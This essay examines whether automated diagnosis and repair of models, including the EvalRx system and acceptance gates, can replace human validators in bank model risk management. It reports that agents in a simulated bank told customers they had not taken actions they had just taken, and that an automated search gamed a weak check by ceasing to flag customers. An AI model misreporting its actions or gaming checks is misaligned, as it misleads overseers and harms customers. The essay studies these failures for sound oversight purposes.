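# Can automated prescriptions from model evaluations replace human interpretation in model risk management?

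## What model validators do and what automation would take over

Model risk management is the work of finding, limiting and monitoring the harm that an organisation's models can do. Banks have developed it furthest, because they use statistical models to estimate who will repay a loan, which card payments are fraudulent and how much capital to hold against losses. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026 as non-binding advice, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. This definition includes a formula that scores loan applicants but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

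Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, point out that even a correct model becomes dangerous in conditions it wasn't designed for. For example, a model fitted to homeowners may predict their defaults well but still cause harm when a business unit applies it to students. Banks also consider how much money depends on a model's output and what the output is used for. Regulators call this materiality, and more material models get stricter oversight.

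### Developers, validators and auditors

Developers choose the data and the method, build the model and run the first tests. Validators, who are independent of the developers, test the model again and judge whether and how the bank may use it. Internal auditors check whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the developers' or validators' work.

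Validators are kept separate from developers because developers have their own choices to defend, and often a business unit waiting for the model. Regulators want validators to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator who finds a fault but cannot get anyone to act on it has not provided effective challenge. In a survey by the industry association ProSight (2026), 89% of institutions had their model risk staff report to an independent control group such as risk management. Developers usually outnumber validators. RMA (2023), the association of bank risk managers that later became part of ProSight, found a median of two development staff for each member of validation staff.

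Validators may approve a model, approve it with limits on its use, or record a finding that the developers must resolve. Forty percent of ProSight's respondents said that if a review found a severe enough problem, their institutions would stop using the model until the problem was fixed.

### The three parts of validation

Validators start with conceptual soundness, asking whether the model's assumptions, data and method suit its purpose, ideally before anyone uses it. They may not be able to follow the theory of a very complex model fully, and the Federal Reserve accepts that it may be more practical to compare the model with others or measure its interpretability. Much of this work concerns data. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend automated rules that flag impossible values, such as a negative credit score, and statistical methods that flag unusual ones. They also recommend checking the unusual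 values in context, since an extreme income may belong to a rich applicant or come from a typing error.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. The bank sets thresholds for acceptable error, and if errors persistently exceed them, it considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Recalibrating means rescaling the predictions to match observed rates without changing the rest of the model. Delay makes outcomes analysis difficult, because a loan may take a year or more to default.

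Ongoing monitoring lasts as long as the model is in use. The regulators note that products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data and market conditions may all change during that time. A model that passes every test at approval can therefore perform worse later, even if its code hasn't changed.

### From a test result to a changed model

Between a test and a corrected model lie four steps, and software could take over any of them without the others.

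Measuring produces the evaluation output, which consists of scores, errors, records of individual cases and alerts. Diagnosing produces a claim about why the model fails. "The model predicts too few defaults among borrowers under 25" is a measurement, because it states only where the model fails. "It does so because young borrowers have short credit histories, and the model treats a short history as a clean one" is a diagnosis, and it could be false even though the measurement is right. Prescribing means choosing a corrective action, such as recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the model. An automated prescription is a specific corrective action that software derives from the evaluation output.

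The last step is deciding whether to adopt the fix. A person can decide, or the organisation can use an acceptance gate, a rule set in advance that any fix must satisfy. A gate might require that the fix reduce error on held-out data, meaning cases not used to choose the fix. It might also cap the number of broken cases, meaning those the model got right before the fix and gets wrong after it.

Software that automates the measuring step is already common. *A new automated model validation tool for financial institutions*, a paper in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, describes software that tests linear and logistic regression models in seven areas, from the data sets to stress testing, and then writes the validation report as a PDF. A validator still has to interpret the tables. The US guidance is brief on the steps after measurement. A bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating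 or redeveloping a model when its performance strays from expectations, but the regulators give no rule for choosing among these options.

### One gap, four causes

Suppose a credit model predicts that 4% of borrowers in one segment will default within a year, but 6% do.

The first possible explanation is chance. If the segment holds 200 loans, the model expected 8 defaults and the bank saw 12. Even if the true rate is exactly 4%, there is about an 11% chance of 12 or more defaults. A bank that watches fifty such segments should expect about five to look this bad in any year, even if nothing is wrong in any of them. The right action is to leave the model alone and gather more data. With 2,000 loans, the same percentages mean 120 defaults against an expected 80, and the probability falls below one in 10,000. These calculations assume that defaults are independent. In a recession they are not,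 so the real probability of a wide gap is somewhat higher.

Suppose, then, that the segment holds 2,000 loans and luck is an unlikely explanation.

One possibility is a faulty data feed. The credit bureau's count of missed payments has started to arrive blank, and the bank's software turns each blank into a zero. Applicants with poor records appear to have missed no payments, and the model predicts 4% where correct inputs would have given 6%. Nothing is wrong with the model, so the bank should repair the feed and rescore the affected applicants.

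Alternatively, the mix of applicants may have changed. Suppose salaried borrowers default at 3% and self-employed borrowers at 9%, and the model has no input that separates them. When developers built the model, one borrower in six was self-employed, so the average default rate was 4%. Now half are, so the average is 6%, even though neither group has become riskier. The model needs a new input and a more recent sample, and the bank may want to restrict its use until the model has both.

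The cause could instead be an economic shock, such as the closure of a large employer, that raises default rates by half in both groups. The model may still rank riskier borrowers above safer ones, even though every prediction is too low. A temporary overlay (an adjustment on top of the model's output), perhaps with tighter lending, may be enough. If the change lasts, the bank can recalibrate the model.

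In all four cases, the model predicted a 4% default rate and the observed rate was 6%. The most obvious repair, multiplying every prediction by 1.5, closes the gap whatever the cause. If the cause was the feed, the model will predict 9% for the same borrowers once someone fixes it. If it was the mix of borrowers, the bank now predicts 6% for salaried borrowers who default at 3% and for self-employed borrowers who default at 9%, so the average is right but the prediction for each group is wrong. If it was a shock, the predictions will be too high when the economy recovers. Held-out data would expose the mistake only if the gap was due to chance. In the other three cases, loans held out from the same months have the same blanks, new applicants or lost jobs, so the recalibrated model passes.

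To tell the causes apart, a validator needs information that the score does not contain. The number of loans and the results in other periods help the validator judge whether the result is due to chance. To check the feed, the validator would count blank values by date, compare a sample with the bureau's own records and look for recent software changes. The validator can use default rates by type of borrower to distinguish a change in the mix of borrowers, which leaves the rates within each type steady, from a shock, which raises them together and probably raises rates in other segments too. Unemployment figures also help identify a shock.

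Software could fetch much of this evidence if someone has connected it to the right databases and thought of the right comparisons. Other evidence may not be in any database. A sales manager might know that a new broker began sending self-employed applicants in March, and someone at the bureau might know that a file format changed. The bank may never have recorded who was self-employed. Causes can also overlap. The closure that raises default rates may also push people into self-employment, and then estimating how much of the gap is due to each cause depends partly on assumptions.

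### Why banks want automation

The usual argument for automation is the number of models, though the figures support it unevenly. *Model Risk*, the trade publication Risk.net's summary of its 2026 study of 44 banks, reports inventories ranging from 25–74 models at some banks to 2,500–4,999 at one of the largest US institutions. Most banks are far below the top of that range. Deloitte (2025) surveyed banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and found averages of 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium ones and 365 at large ones. These numbers had been stable since 2023.

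The range of things that validators must look at has grown more clearly. Deloitte found that about 75% of banks use models for environmental and social risks, up from 39% in 2023. In ProSight's survey, 60% of respondents now run their programmes for "non-model tools" (calculations that do not meet the definition of a model) under model risk management, up from 38% a year earlier.

Validation staffing has not kept up with the workload. Respondents at banks of every size told ProSight that they had fewer staff than they wanted, and they named cost (69%) and talent (55%) among the main barriers to doing more validation. Risk.net describes a function with a growing AI workload and flat resources. These findings reflect strain rather than a count of overdue validations, and managers in most departments would like more people, but the coverage figures suggest that the shortage is real. About 30%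 of institutions do not validate their lowest-risk models, which may be a sensible way to save resources, but 42% never validate the AI systems they list in a separate inventory, which is harder to justify.

The other pressure is speed, because a review that takes weeks will come too late if models come to act without waiting for a person. The best evidence on how far this has gone in Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey, though the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry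 out tasks in several steps with some independence. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. That 2% is a share of use cases, while the newer 2% is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

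IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports more ambitious figures from a survey of 300 banking leaders, 76% of whom expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. FT Longitude conducted the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell software to banks, and respondents face no consequences if their forecasts are wrong. The official survey is the better guide to the present. Both surveys found weaknesses in how firms manage models after deployment. Only 19% of the banks in the vendors' survey monitored model drift in real time, and Lewis Silkin notes that the British firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it.

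### Three positions on the validator's reading

The most ambitious position is that software can replace expert interpretation at every step from measurement to the adopted fix. The 76% who expect autonomous decisions lean towards this view, but they were asked about lending and risk decisions, and someone could accept autonomy there and still want people to validate the models used to make them. Few people apply this view in validation itself. Risk.net found banks using one language model to grade another's output when they test generative AI, but few let that grade lead to sign-off without a person involved.

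A second group would let software act within limits that people approved beforehand. Aurelio Maccario, head of group risk management at UniCredit, says that once the boundaries and rules are set, the bank is "ready to run". Several participants from regulated firms argued in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, and that firms should put more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has made a similar point about agents in finance generally, though not about validators. She called reliance on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, a forum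 with industry, have suggested predefined circuit breakers for some of the riskier uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

The third position, that software should only assist, is the usual one among people who run validation. In *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, a sponsored article on Risk.net, Dorothee Ancira, head of internal validation at Santander UK, describes software that gathers the material for a validation and drafts the first report, but insists that a human will be accountable for the result. In the same article, Carlos Diaz of the consultancy McKinsey says that agents will not replace validators. He adds that many banks report validations 20–30% faster with conventional automation, though McKinsey advises banks, so the figure warrants some care. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk management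 at Citigroup, told Moody's that many institutions are writing policies that require a human in the loop or keep AI out of models for business decisions.

In the default-rate example, software under the first view detects the gap, attributes it to a change in the applicant mix, refits the model and installs the new version. Under the second, the bank might have authorised the software to raise predictions by up to a tenth without review. Going from 4% to 6% is an increase of half, so the software would have to stop and refer the case to a person. Under the third, the software assembles the default rates by group and perhaps suggests a cause, and a validator decides what to do. The second view therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote the limits, because they had to predict which changes would be safe before seeing the case.

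The third relies on the validator. Human review is by far the most common control on AI in ProSight's survey, used by 71% of institutions. But only one bank in five uses tools to monitor whether its human checks on generative AI are effective, according to the Risk.net study reported in WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. In a 2024 article, the consultancy Treliant wrote that humans must always own model risk management, but also that dependence on human observation was becoming a significant cost and risk to banks.

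## EvalRx: automatic diagnosis and repair of foundation models

EvalRx is open-source software that uses a model's test results to look for the cause of its failures, proposes a fix and tests the fix on cases it has not used before. In *EvalRx*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model family and input type that they tried. Their work is probably the strongest technical case for automated prescriptions so far, mainly because they wrote down the rule that a fix must satisfy and counted the cases that some of their fixes broke.

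Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and that other people then use for many purposes. They do different work from the credit model in the default-rate example. Their uses in finance include summarising documents, answering customers' questions, extracting information for lending and supporting compliance reviews (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*).

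EvalRx needs a fixed set of test cases with known correct answers, whereas self-healing machine learning tries to correct a model while it is in use. Correct answers are easy to get for questions about a chart but harder to get for loans, because defaults take a long time to appear.

### From wrong answers to a testable claim

EvalRx first runs the model on the labelled cases and records which answers are right. Before any analysis, it assigns each case to an exploration set or a confirmation set. It searches only on the exploration set, then uses the confirmation set once, at the end, to compare the old version of the model with the repaired one.

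The work then goes through five stages: probing, exploring, diagnosing, verifying and repairing.

Probing produces a table of signals for every case. Using only the model's answers, EvalRx can check, for example, whether rewording a question changes the answer, whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it keeps to the required format. If the developers have access to the model's internals, EvalRx can also measure attention or the probabilities behind each word. If none of the built-in tools measures a suspected fault, a coding agent writes a new one and runs it in an isolated environment. Some developers choose fixes for credit models using feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. In EvalRx, feature attribution can supply a signal but does not count as a diagnosis.

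In the exploring stage, EvalRx tests which signals are associated with failure. A language model agent then turns the most promising associations into one to three hypotheses about the cause.

Each hypothesis takes the form of what Liu and colleagues call a contract, which has five parts:

- the mechanism that supposedly causes the failures
- a rule that picks out the cases to which the claim applies
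- the direction of the expected effect
- the measurement, the statistical test and the smallest effect that would count
- the grade of evidence required

EvalRx freezes the contract before running the test. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that underuses short sounds in a recording. This claim can't be tested until someone specifies which recordings depend on a short sound, what change to the recording should alter the answer, and in which direction. A contract might state that deleting the short sound should change the answer at least ten percentage points less often than deleting a long one.

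Language models write fluent explanations for almost any pattern, and anyone who sees a result first can adjust the explanation to fit it. A frozen contract prevents this and also requires rival explanations to make different predictions. In the default-rate example, a change in the mix of applicants and an economic shock would each need its own prediction about default rates within the groups.

The verifying stage runs the frozen test and returns one of three verdicts. A hypothesis is supported if the effect has the predicted direction, reaches the minimum size and survives the correction for multiple tests. It is refuted if the evidence contradicts the prediction, and otherwise it is inconclusive. EvalRx also records whether the evidence is observational or comes from an intervention. For example, if a model fails more often on long recordings, length may cause the failures or may only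 accompany the real cause. If shortening the same recordings makes the failures go away, the evidence that length is the cause is much stronger.

### Allowing for many tests

If you test enough explanations, one will fit by luck. Suppose a researcher tests nine signals, none related to the model's failures, and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is about 37%. With 26 signals, it is about 74%.

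EvalRx handles this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or a close variant of it. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. With nine tests and a 5% target, the limit is 0.05 × 1/9 (about 0.006) for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/9 (about 0.011) for the next, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that signal and every signal ranked before it. Under the procedure's assumptions, no more than 5% of the accepted signals should be false on average. Because this is less strict than holding every p-value to the 0.006 limit, it misses fewer real effects.

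In one published run, EvalRx evaluated Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. It took 26 measurements and screened nine signals, of which one passed. That signal's p-value was about one in a million, far below the limit of 0.006. At the usual 5% target, the signal with the next-lowest p-value must have been above 0.011. It could still have been below 0.05, and a researcher who tested that signal alone would then have accepted it.

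The correction depends on how many tests one counts. If EvalRx chose the nine signals because they already looked promising, the correction should use 26. That makes little difference for this signal, because multiplying its p-value by 26 still gives about one in 40,000. It could matter for weaker signals, such as some from a run on sorting words, where EvalRx took 44 measurements, screened 15 signals and kept seven. No procedure can correct for patterns that an agent looked at but never declared.

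### The repair ladder and the acceptance gate

Once it has a supported hypothesis, EvalRx looks for a repair, starting with the least invasive that might work. The first tier changes only the input, for example by rewriting the prompt or requiring a particular format. The second changes the scaffold, which is the code around the model that prepares its inputs, calls tools and combines its answers. The third changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without permanently altering the model. The fourth changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and so creates a new model.

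On ChartQA, the winning repair was a second-tier procedure that makes the model transcribe the chart and then look at the details again. For word sorting, it was a first-tier instruction to copy the words exactly.

EvalRx tries out candidate repairs on the exploration set, picks the best and freezes it. The repair then has to pass the acceptance gate, which Liu and colleagues write as a product of four conditions. In slightly simplified notation:

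A = [hypothesis supported] × [Δ > δ] × [R ≤ ρ] × [tier ≤ L]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so if any condition fails, the product is 0 and the old version stays.

The first condition requires a diagnosis that passed its frozen test. In the second, Δ is the improvement in the targeted behaviour, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. Measuring Δ by running both versions on the same unseen cases removes a lot of noise, because neither version can benefit from an easier sample. The third condition limits the damage to other behaviour, where R is the loss outside the target and ρ is the largest loss the organisation will tolerate. The fourth condition keeps the repair within the highest tier people have approved.

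R compares the repaired version with both the original model and its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, ten successive repairs could each reduce performance elsewhere by 1%, and each would look acceptable on its own. EvalRx must also use fresh cases for each round, since a confirmation set already used to judge one repair is no longer unseen.

EvalRx requires explicit human approval to change the weights, raise the approved tier or deploy the result. In practice, it acts within limits set beforehand (δ, ρ and L). Somebody has to choose these limits, and Liu and colleagues do not publish the values they used.

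### What the experiments found

The study covered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron families, which ranged from about 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. The text tests covered word sorting, causal judgement, school mathematics and multi-step questions. The vision tests covered charts, spatial relations and whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. The audio tests covered general understanding of sound and whether a model reports sounds that aren't there. The agent that ran the main experiments used Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model than the ones it was repairing.

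Average accuracy across the tests in each of the twelve combinations rose by 1.4 to 10.9 percentage points, with a mean gain of 5.8. Accuracy rose in 30 of the 36 individual settings (14 of 16 in text, 10 of 12 in vision and 6 of 8 in audio). Gemma's and Nemotron's accuracy on spatial relations did not change. In audio, Gemma improved a lot in general understanding but not on invented sounds, while Nemotron did much better on invented sounds than on general understanding.

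The results for three sizes of Gemma may explain some of the failures. All three initially got between 16% and 19% of answers right on spatial relations, but the two larger versions gained 22.7 and 19.3 points, while the smallest gained nothing. EvalRx is based on the assumption that a model often has an ability it fails to use reliably. A better prompt or procedure can bring out an existing ability but can't supply a missing one, and the smallest Gemma may have lacked the ability to handle spatial relations.

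The developers repeated the text experiments with a different agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose in 12 of 16 settings, by 5.1 points on average, so the method does not depend on one company's agent.

Improvement in all twelve combinations is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. EvalRx keeps the old version whenever a repair fails on the confirmation set, so a combination can show a gain or no change but never a loss. It counts as improved if at least one of its repairs passed. The published gains are also slightly inflated, because they come from the same comparison that decides whether to accept a repair, and repairs that were lucky on those cases are more likely to pass. Measuring the gains on a third set of cases would give a cleaner estimate.

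The bias matters most for small gains, and the large gains are much more reliable. On a test of 125 cases, a gain of about five points might mean 12 cases fixed and six broken. A useless change that affected 18 cases would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

### Cases fixed and cases broken

An accuracy score doesn't show how many cases a repair fixed and how many it broke. Liu and colleagues give both counts for three case studies. The other figures in the table are calculated from the reported ones. On ChartQA, for example, the repair fixed 45 cases and broke 6, a net gain of 39. Accuracy rose by 30.5 points, from 49.2% to 79.7%, so there must have been about 128 cases. The third case study is MMAU, the test of general audio understanding.

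| Case study | Cases (derived) | Right before (derived) | Fixed | Broken | Right after (derived) | Share of right answers broken (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, Gemma | 128 | 63 | 45 | 6 | 102 | 10% |
| Word sorting, Nemotron | 125 | 15 | 22 | 5 | 32 | 33% |
| MMAU, Gemma | 128 | 55 | 30 | 8 | 77 | 15% |

None of the three improvements is likely to be luck. If a repair had no real effect beyond shuffling the answers, it should break about as many cases as it fixes. The chance of a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would then be about 0.15%, and the chances for the other two repairs are even lower.

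The answers that the repair broke are harder to judge. On word sorting, five of the 15 answers that had been right became wrong, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The model was also nearly useless at the task before the repair, and it still gets three-quarters of the cases wrong. The ChartQA and MMAU figures are more worrying for a bank, because users will notice when a model that is right half the time loses a tenth or a seventh of its right answers.

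Some of these cases might have changed without any repair. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) tested repairs to an AI assistant that helps people use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. They also reran the unchanged assistant, and about a quarter of its answers changed. In one run, the overall rate moved by only 1.6 points although 27 of 188 answers had changed. Liu and colleagues report no such rerun, so it's unclear how many of the 6, 5 and 8 broken cases the repairs caused. Rerunning the unchanged model would take little compute, and any gate that counts broken cases ought to include such a rerun.

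Even with a perfect count, someone has to decide how much breakage is acceptable. Among other repairs, Jiang and colleagues tested a new prompt that stopped the assistant from asking needless questions. Its good effects outnumbered the bad by about four to one, close to the ratios for word sorting and MMAU. They concluded that the trade-off needed expert judgement before deployment.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses a fixed rule to make the same decision. In its simulation, a lender screens customers by who owns them. A supervisor then reinterprets the screening rule, and the lender's software starts to flag too many customers. An automatic search proposes changes to the software. The fixed rule admits a change only if it clearly reduces the targeted kind of error and introduces errors in no more than 0.5% of previously correct cases. It admitted 144 of 7,449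 proposals, and none of those 144 increased errors on the historical cases Akhtyamov had set aside.

He then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which accepted any change that reduced the visible errors. It let through 550 changes, 309 of which were harmful. The simulated analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging customers. In 49 of 90 runs, the software ended up missing more than a tenth of the customers it should have flagged.

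The experiment gives good support for using a gate, but weaker support for this particular one. The data were synthetic, and the proposals came from a random search over a short list of edits. Akhtyamov also points out that the cases used to choose changes and those used to check them came from the same stream, so zero harmful changes was the expected result.

None of the three EvalRx repairs would have met Akhtyamov's limit of 0.5%. On ChartQA, breaking just one of the 63 right answers is already 1.6%. A bank that wanted a limit this strict would need thousands of test cases to apply it, and it would also reject some good fixes. In Akhtyamov's hardest setting, the gate blocked the correct change in five runs out of ten. When he raised the limit to 1%, all ten runs recovered and no harmful change got through. He calls the limit a policy parameter, which seems right, because test data can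 show what each limit would have blocked but not how many missed sanctions alerts are worth one faster repair.

A percentage also gives every broken case the same weight. Six newly misread charts may be acceptable if the repair corrects 45 others. But a validator would probably object if all six were questions about the fees on one product, or if all six came from customers who write in a second language. The gate can check for such a pattern if somebody anticipated it and set a separate limit for those cases.

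### What the diagnosis contributes

The repairs passed a test on unseen cases, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the diagnoses that way. EvalRx allows for a separate set of cases on which to verify hypotheses, but in these experiments they ran the frozen tests on the exploration set, which is where the hypotheses came from.

Testing frozen claims on the same data that suggested them undoes part of the benefit of freezing them. Suppose an agent notices that a model fails more often on charts with red bars, freezes that claim, and tests it on the same charts. The claim will pass whether or not red bars matter anywhere else. The problem is smaller when the test involves an intervention, since recolouring the bars and rerunning the model produces new information even on old charts.

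Liu and colleagues say they made this choice because fewer hypotheses reached the required level of evidence in pilot runs with held-out data. They attribute the drop to having only a few examples of each type of failure. They may well be right, but false hypotheses would also fail more often on new data, and the pilot runs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The MMAU run raises a different doubt, because EvalRx improved accuracy without a supported diagnosis. It tested three hypotheses about why Gemma misunderstood recordings, refuted one and found the other two inconclusive. It then tried a repair inspired by the inconclusive ones, in which the model verifies its answer before committing to it, and accuracy rose from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues accurately label this an empirical repair whose mechanism remains unresolved. However, the gate's formula, applied literally,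 would have rejected the repair because the formula's first condition was not met. They don't report how many of the other gains rest on a supported diagnosis.

So the diagnosis may contribute little, and a strong agent that simply tried many prompts and procedures might do as well. Testing this would require giving both methods the same budget, a comparison that Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

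*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for DARC, a system that uses a diagnosis to decide which remedies an AI agent may try after a failure. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the diagnosis made the search much smaller, but accuracy was the same as with a search through the whole library of remedies.

In the same study, a wrong diagnosis could erase the benefit of a remedy. On a task of extracting data from financial reports, accuracy was 94.5% with remedies that matched the diagnosed fault, 80.5% with a general playbook and 37.75% with mismatched remedies, about the same as with no remedy. On a third set of tasks, though, the mismatched remedies slightly outperformed the general playbook on one of two measures. On ALFWorld, telling the agent its diagnosis without changing what it could do left its score unchanged at about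 39%.

*RESKILL* (2026), another study of repairing language agents, found that direct repair often does about as well as diagnosis-guided repair for the first round or two, since many failures have an obvious cause that one patch can fix. If the first patch is incomplete, direct repair tends to stop making progress because it keeps little record of which explanations have already failed. Together the two studies suggest that a diagnosis mostly saves effort, and saves more on harder faults.

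A bank has a further reason to want to know why a repair works. In the default-rate example, the wrong repair could pass on loans held out from the same months, and EvalRx's confirmation cases likewise come from the same benchmark as its exploration cases. Passing the gate shows only that a repair works on cases like those in the test. Whether it will keep working when conditions change depends on why it works, which the MMAU run did not establish.

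Liu and colleagues did not compare EvalRx with human experts either, so nobody knows whether a good validator would have reached the same diagnoses or found better repairs. Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence on diagnosis. Their support assistant uses software to sort each failure by cause, such as missing documentation, failed retrieval or a poor prompt. Three scientists labelled 150 exchanges and a fourth settled disagreements. The software agreed with them on 108 at first and on 123 after people had improved its rules. On the 52 exchanges not used to improve the rules, agreement rose from 35 to 40, so the improved software still differed from the experts in almost a quarter of cases. Choosing from a short list of known causes is presumably easier than proposing causes from scratch, as EvalRx tries to do.

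### From the model to the deployed system

Liu and colleagues call the record of an EvalRx run a health card. It contains the failure type, the frozen hypothesis, the verdict, the repair and the paired results. They describe the card as evidence for technical review and monitoring, but say it does not by itself certify safety or regulatory compliance.

One reason for the caution is that a bank deploys a model as part of a larger system. Payzun and colleagues, who draw on experience of validating such systems at the consultancy Prometeia, argue that good benchmark results should never be enough for approval. A deployed assistant also retrieves documents, calls tools and passes difficult cases to people, and any of these steps can fail even when the model performs well. Their position paper reports no experiment, and consultants who validate whole systems have an interest in the conclusion.

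In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open models in a simulated retail bank whose rules paraphrase European law on credit, payments, data protection and other areas. Each model handled the same 156 cases in five scaffolds. In one, the bank's software looked everything up in advance; in another, the model had to search for the relevant policy; in a third, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it took effect.

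Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly varied modestly across the five scaffolds, from 87.3% to 92.1%. For one model, a version of Qwen, it varied by 11.5 percentage points. That model was the most compliant of the four when the scaffold included a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy. Another model performed about equally well in all five scaffolds.

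The evidence that scaffolds affect models differently is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it comes from mid-sized models with their reasoning switched off. Huyut also cites work by David Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety across six models, though Gringras too found large effects for particular models. A bank runs a particular model, and the scaffold could affect that model strongly even if the average effect is small.

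These differences are as large as many of EvalRx's gains. They matter more for its second-tier repairs, which are themselves changes to the scaffold. The procedure that helped Gemma with recordings makes the model check its answer before giving it. A bank whose assistant already has a reviewer might gain much less from it, or nothing, and would still pay for the extra computation.

A bank could run the gate on the whole system, since the formula doesn't require the version under test to be a bare model. It could treat the assistant, with its documents, tools and scaffold, as one version, and compare the system before and after the repair on the same cases. Akhtyamov's gate tests scaffold changes this way, though only in simulation, and Jiang and colleagues replayed real users' questions to measure their repairs. Payzun and colleagues similarly recommend rerunning accepted cases, known failures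 and high-risk scenarios whenever a bank replaces a model, a prompt template or a retrieval tool. They also recommend rerunning tasks with one component switched off or held fixed, which helps to locate the fault.

I think the reply succeeds as far as the logic goes, but it makes the test much more expensive.

 An agent that can refund fees or move money cannot practise on real accounts, so the bank has to build a simulated one, as Huyut did. The scoring also has to cover what the system did as well as what it wrote. In about 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's experiment, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action which it had in fact just taken. Typically it processed a late withdrawal from a loan and then explained that the deadline had passed. A gate that scored only the final message would have counted these cases as correct. (Two language models identified the denials,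 and Huyut checked a sample by hand, so the figure is approximate.)

A result for the whole system also goes out of date sooner. If an outside company hosts and updates the model, the system's behaviour may change even if the bank's scaffold does not, and Akhtyamov acknowledges that his design does not prevent this. The bank would have to rerun the gate after changes it did not make and may not hear about.

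The gate also depends on correct labels for the historical cases. When the supervisor in Akhtyamov's simulation reinterpreted the screening rule, those cases still carried labels based on the old interpretation. The gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct one, because every correct change looked like a new error. It worked only after the cases had new labels. In a real bank, compliance staff would have to write the new interpretation as a rule that software can apply to old cases, and if they wrote it wrongly, the search would optimise for the mistake.

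## Models that correct themselves after deployment

Drift is a change in conditions that can make a model predict worse after approval. It can affect the inputs (more applicants are self-employed) or the relationship between the inputs and the outcome (the same kind of applicant now defaults more often). The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, either on a schedule or when monitoring software raises an alert. Self-healing machine learning would replace this fixed response with software that works out why the model got worse, chooses a repair to suit the cause, tests it and installs it.

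### When retraining does harm

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea with the example of a faulty sensor. The fault affects only one batch of new data, in which 80% of the labels (the recorded outcomes) are unrelated to the inputs.

Suppose the model is normally right 90% of the time and the corrupted labels are coin flips. Its measured accuracy falls to 58%, because its predictions match 90% of the true labels, which make up a fifth of the total, and 50% of the rest. This triggers an alert, although the predictions are as good as ever. Software might then retrain the model on this batch. If 10% of patients in one group and 90% in another have a disease, the corrupted labels put the rates at 42% and 58%, so the new model predicts fairly similar risks for two very different groups. By the time the new model goes into use, the sensor is working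 again, and the old model would have done better.

Rauba and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not test it in an experiment. Retraining is often the right choice, and in their simulations it did much better than leaving the model unchanged.

Retraining on a schedule doesn't prevent the mistake, since the bad batch may arrive just before the scheduled date. Alerts that trigger retraining, meanwhile, react to noise. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared schedules with alerts in 3,933 runs on synthetic data, network-intrusion records and loans from the online lender LendingClub, with a fixed number of retrains available in each run. When the model stayed frozen between retrains, a plain schedule beat both types of alert under sudden and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 percentage points on the synthetic data. Alerts based on the error rate had often used most of their retrains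 on random fluctuations before the drift began. Alerts did better only when the data kept switching between two patterns. If the model learned a little from every new case, the choice between schedules and alerts hardly mattered.

Dasari also looked at a card-fraud dataset in which the distributions of 190 of 428 inputs had changed by the second half. The fraud model did not consistently get worse, so software that retrained whenever the inputs changed would have retrained a model that still worked.

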